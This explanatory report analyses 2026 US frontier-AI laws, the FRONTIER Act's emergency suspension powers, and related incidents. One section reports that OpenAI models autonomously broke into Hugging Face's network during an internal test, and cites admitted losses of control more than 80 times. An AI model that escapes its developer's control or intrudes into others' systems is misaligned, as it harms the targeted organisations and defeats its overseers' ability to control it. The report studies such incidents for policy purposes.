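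Legislators have shown more interest in auditors than in insurance. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Weil wants to amend it to tie that duty to insurance. Connecticut created a pilot program for such auditors in 2026. A California bill that would have given certified developers a liability shield failed. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, wrote a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophes.

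A legislature could begin by requiring $300 million of cover, the amount OpenAI reportedly found, and raise the figure as the market grows, rather than wait until insurers can cover a $2 billion theft. If the insurer checks the server before setting the price, the safeguard would cut the premium on such a policy from about $9 million a year to $3 million for the developer with the poorly protected server. That saves more than the safeguard's $5 million cost.

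## Frontier AI laws and emergency orders

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. These laws mainly govern what the companies must disclose, not whether they could pay for a disaster. A bill in Congress would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model before it does any harm.

### What the state laws punish

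Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

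Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

| What California punishes | How someone could discover it before any harm |
|---|---|
| A missing or inadequate document | By looking at the developer's website |
| A false statement about risk | Usually through a whistleblower or a subpoena |
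| A breach of the developer's own framework | Sometimes from published test results, otherwise from inside the company |
| An unreported incident | Usually too late, because something has already gone wrong |

The attorney general can seek a penalty for any of these violations without waiting for a catastrophe. The penalty section has no cure period, so if a developer publishes its framework a month late, the attorney general can still seek a penalty, although a quick correction may reduce the amount.

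In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, though nobody had alleged that the model caused harm. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Outsiders can therefore raise a possible breach early, but may never learn how the state responded.

A developer can comply with SB 53 by promising very little, as with Illinois's proposed liability shield. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the framework and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The developer with the poorly protected server might therefore break the law only if it had promised better security.

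A single $1 million penalty is also too small to make the developer buy its $5 million safeguard. According to the same analysis, amendments removed an earlier maximum penalty of $10 million. At that maximum, the safeguard would have cost less than the expected penalty if the chance of being penalized was above 50%.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that a new state office, funded by developer fees, will write rules and enforce the act. An office with its own staff is more likely to read the frameworks than an attorney general who also has other cases to handle.

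Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The yearly audits it requires start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a developer's servers may find a broken security commitment before a thief exploits it.

California and New York also let developers comply by meeting equivalent standards from elsewhere. In New York, the new office can recognize another law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The recognized standard does not have to require incident reports to New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office must withdraw its recognition if the standard no longer qualifies. Recognizing other standards spares developers from writing the same report twice, but New York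 officials may hear about an incident late or not at all.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company informed law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

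Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack on their own during an internal test.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it apparently did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. At a hearing on August 10, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

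The laws in New York and Illinois would probably not have required a report either. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

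It is unclear whether OpenAI's models deceived the company or just used every available means to complete their task. The test was apparently not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so that condition was arguably met. Arnold and Llerena think a materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to show, because the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also object that a developer may have to investigate thoroughly before it can tell whether it must report, even though the report is meant to give officials what they need to investigate. New York's shorter deadline does not solve this problem.

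The definition also fits badly with the theft of model weights. If thieves copied the weights from the poorly protected server, the developer might not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt, which could be too late to warn software makers. The California State Assembly's analysis attributes part of the problem to amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

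Developers have a reasonable interest in not reporting every strange test result. But the state laws require little more than a date and a short description, so a broader duty would not burden them much. Arnold and Llerena suggest that less urgent incidents could have a longer deadline, which would let a company deal with the problem before writing a full report.

### The lawsuit over the intrusion

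California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, October 2). On November 16, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Bonta sued the company under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had proper safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its models had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its models more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give the state details of all the incidents.

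OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Under a right to cure like the one in Texas, OpenAI could have argued that these steps ended the matter, but they did not prevent the lawsuit in California.

The penalties may still be small. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both named OpenAI entities responsible, they would owe $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading statement. An injunction might matter more, because it could change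 how OpenAI tests its next model.

OpenAI also took some precautions without a court order. In August it said its upcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that it had paused some internal work involving the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). The same month it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause the work on Astra and when to resume it.

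### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with other sponsors on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Much of it comes from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The last action on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page is the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

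The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, as California does. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework, so a developer could not comply by promising almost nothing. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed auditor, who would submit a report at least every six months.

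A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, with no cure period. If the developer with the poorly protected server violated its framework for a year, it could owe up to $365 million. Even a 1.4 percent chance of owing that much would make the $5 million safeguard worth buying.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody has been hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had lost control. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could dispute borderline cases.

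In return, states would lose much of their power over frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill is meant to displace. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules. Before suing, they would normally have to notify federal officials, but not the company.

The bill has a weakness: when an auditor finds a serious fault that is not an emergency, it does not clearly require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Federal regulations or the developer's own framework might require the developer to follow the recommendations, but Congress could avoid the doubt by making the most important security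 repairs mandatory.

### When the government could suspend a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk that exists now seems to qualify, even if nobody expects the disaster soon. The definition could therefore cover the poorly protected server, which an inspector under the mining act would probably not treat as an emergency. However, a court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

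An order usually starts as a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, an opportunity to cure and a hearing of some kind. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and offer the opportunity to cure promptly after the order takes effect. In such cases the bill, like the mining act's urgent track, lets officials stop the danger before discussing the repair.

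The bill does not say how long the opportunity to cure must last. This flexibility is useful because disconnecting a server might take only an hour, while retraining a model could take weeks. But a Secretary who did not want to confront a company could give it months. A limit of a few days, with no extension unless the developer stops the risky activity, would prevent that.

The Secretary has no basis for an order if the developer removes the risk in time, but can issue one even when no corrective action is known. An order must describe any corrective action that could remove the risk, and the Secretary must lift the order once the risk is no longer imminent.

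The table shows how soon an order could follow an auditor's finding, assuming the auditor takes the full 72 hours, the Secretary acts the same day without prior notice, and everyone then uses all the time allowed.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The auditor refers the matter to the Secretary, who issues a provisional order that takes effect at once |
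| 6 | Congress receives a copy of the order |
| 13 | The developer applies for an expedited hearing |
| 43 | The Secretary decides the developer's application |
| 48 | The provisional order expires after 45 days, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order |
| 138 | A final order issued on day 48 expires after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary has no deadline for acting on the auditor's referral, so the order could come much later or never. The auditor might also take months to notice the danger. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

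Orders could also give developers a reason to take precautions in advance. Suppose the developer with the poorly protected server earns $3 million a day from its model. A 45-day suspension would cost it $135 million in revenue, so a 4 percent annual chance of one would justify buying the safeguard. But if the Secretary always gave notice first, the developer could wait for it, install the safeguard then and lose no revenue. Any incentive to install the safeguard earlier would have to come from the daily penalties for violating the framework.

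To be effective, an emergency order must come before a developer publishes or loses its model's weights. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, and it would normally cover modified versions of the model. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. The developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the moment of release, so the report may come too late for the Secretary to stop an open-weight release. Requiring the report 30 days before release would solve this problem.

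### Anthropic's withdrawn models

The government could already get models withdrawn without the FRONTIER Act. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic was able to withdraw the models because both were hosted.

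The same month, President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary system that would give the government early access to leading models. The order expressly did not require a license. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice. Under such a system, developers have no clear list of conditions to meet before releasing a model.

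The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department used export controls for that purpose again, the developer could ask a court to block the action. The department could still try to justify the controls on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

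### Mistakes and political abuse

The best argument for emergency orders is that a mistaken suspension is usually easier to reverse than a leak. Anthropic restored its suspended models within three weeks, but Meta never regained control of LLaMA after it leaked. A mistaken suspension can still drive customers to a competitor and deprive people of a tool they rely on.

During the intrusion, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. An emergency order could likewise cut defenders off from hosted models during an attack. The FRONTIER Act allows orders that cover only certain users or purposes, so the Secretary could let hospitals and security teams keep their access.

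A narrow order would often be better for the developer too. Shutting down the model on the poorly protected server for 45 days would cost the developer $135 million in revenue. Even if the shutdown removed all risk of theft, it would prevent only about $7 million of expected damage during that time. An order that allowed the model to run only with the safeguard would cost $5 million a year and prevent $40 million of expected damage. The bill also allows this kind of order.

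Political abuse is a more serious objection. The Secretary serves in the President's cabinet and could suspend the model of a company that had criticized the administration, or ignore an auditor's warning about a friendly company. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. The Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses presides over the hearing, although the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

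Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire, a court might never rule on whether it was lawful. A suspension as long as the one in June could therefore escape review. The bill also does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so the public might learn of one only from the company or from Congress.

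The Secretary could not issue another provisional order for the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. That prevents a series of 45-day suspensions, but it does not help a company that has already lost 45 days of business.

The bill limits early review because a judge unfamiliar with the technology could wrongly put a dangerous model back online. The mining act's temporary relief, which has a five-day deadline, offers a compromise. Congress could let a federal judge grant similar relief from provisional orders and keep each order in force until the judge decides. A wrongly accused developer would then lose about one week instead of six weeks.

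A federal court in Washington could review final orders. It would have to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit and could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the review.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to intervene even earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause in AI development.

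The wait would be about as long as a typical cure period but would come before the dangerous step instead of after a violation. If testers found a problem on day 30, the developer could still decide not to use the model. Under a cure period of the same length, the model might already have helped build its successor.

The wait helps only if testers learn something during it and someone can extend it when the testers find a danger. Evaluators inside the laboratory could make better use of the wait because they could start testing before the model was finished.

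David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve their own interests, for example by hindering new competitors. The concern is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which a company seeking an easy advantage would hardly want. Legislators could protect small rivals by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its licensed auditors.

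Foreign competition is harder to deal with. In AISI's tests, closed models led open-weight ones in hacking skills by four to seven months. A two- or three-month wait is a large share of that lead, and American rules cannot make a Chinese developer wait too. The wait would still reduce the chance that an American developer builds on a dangerous model, but each time it applied, a foreign developer that did not wait could catch up a little.
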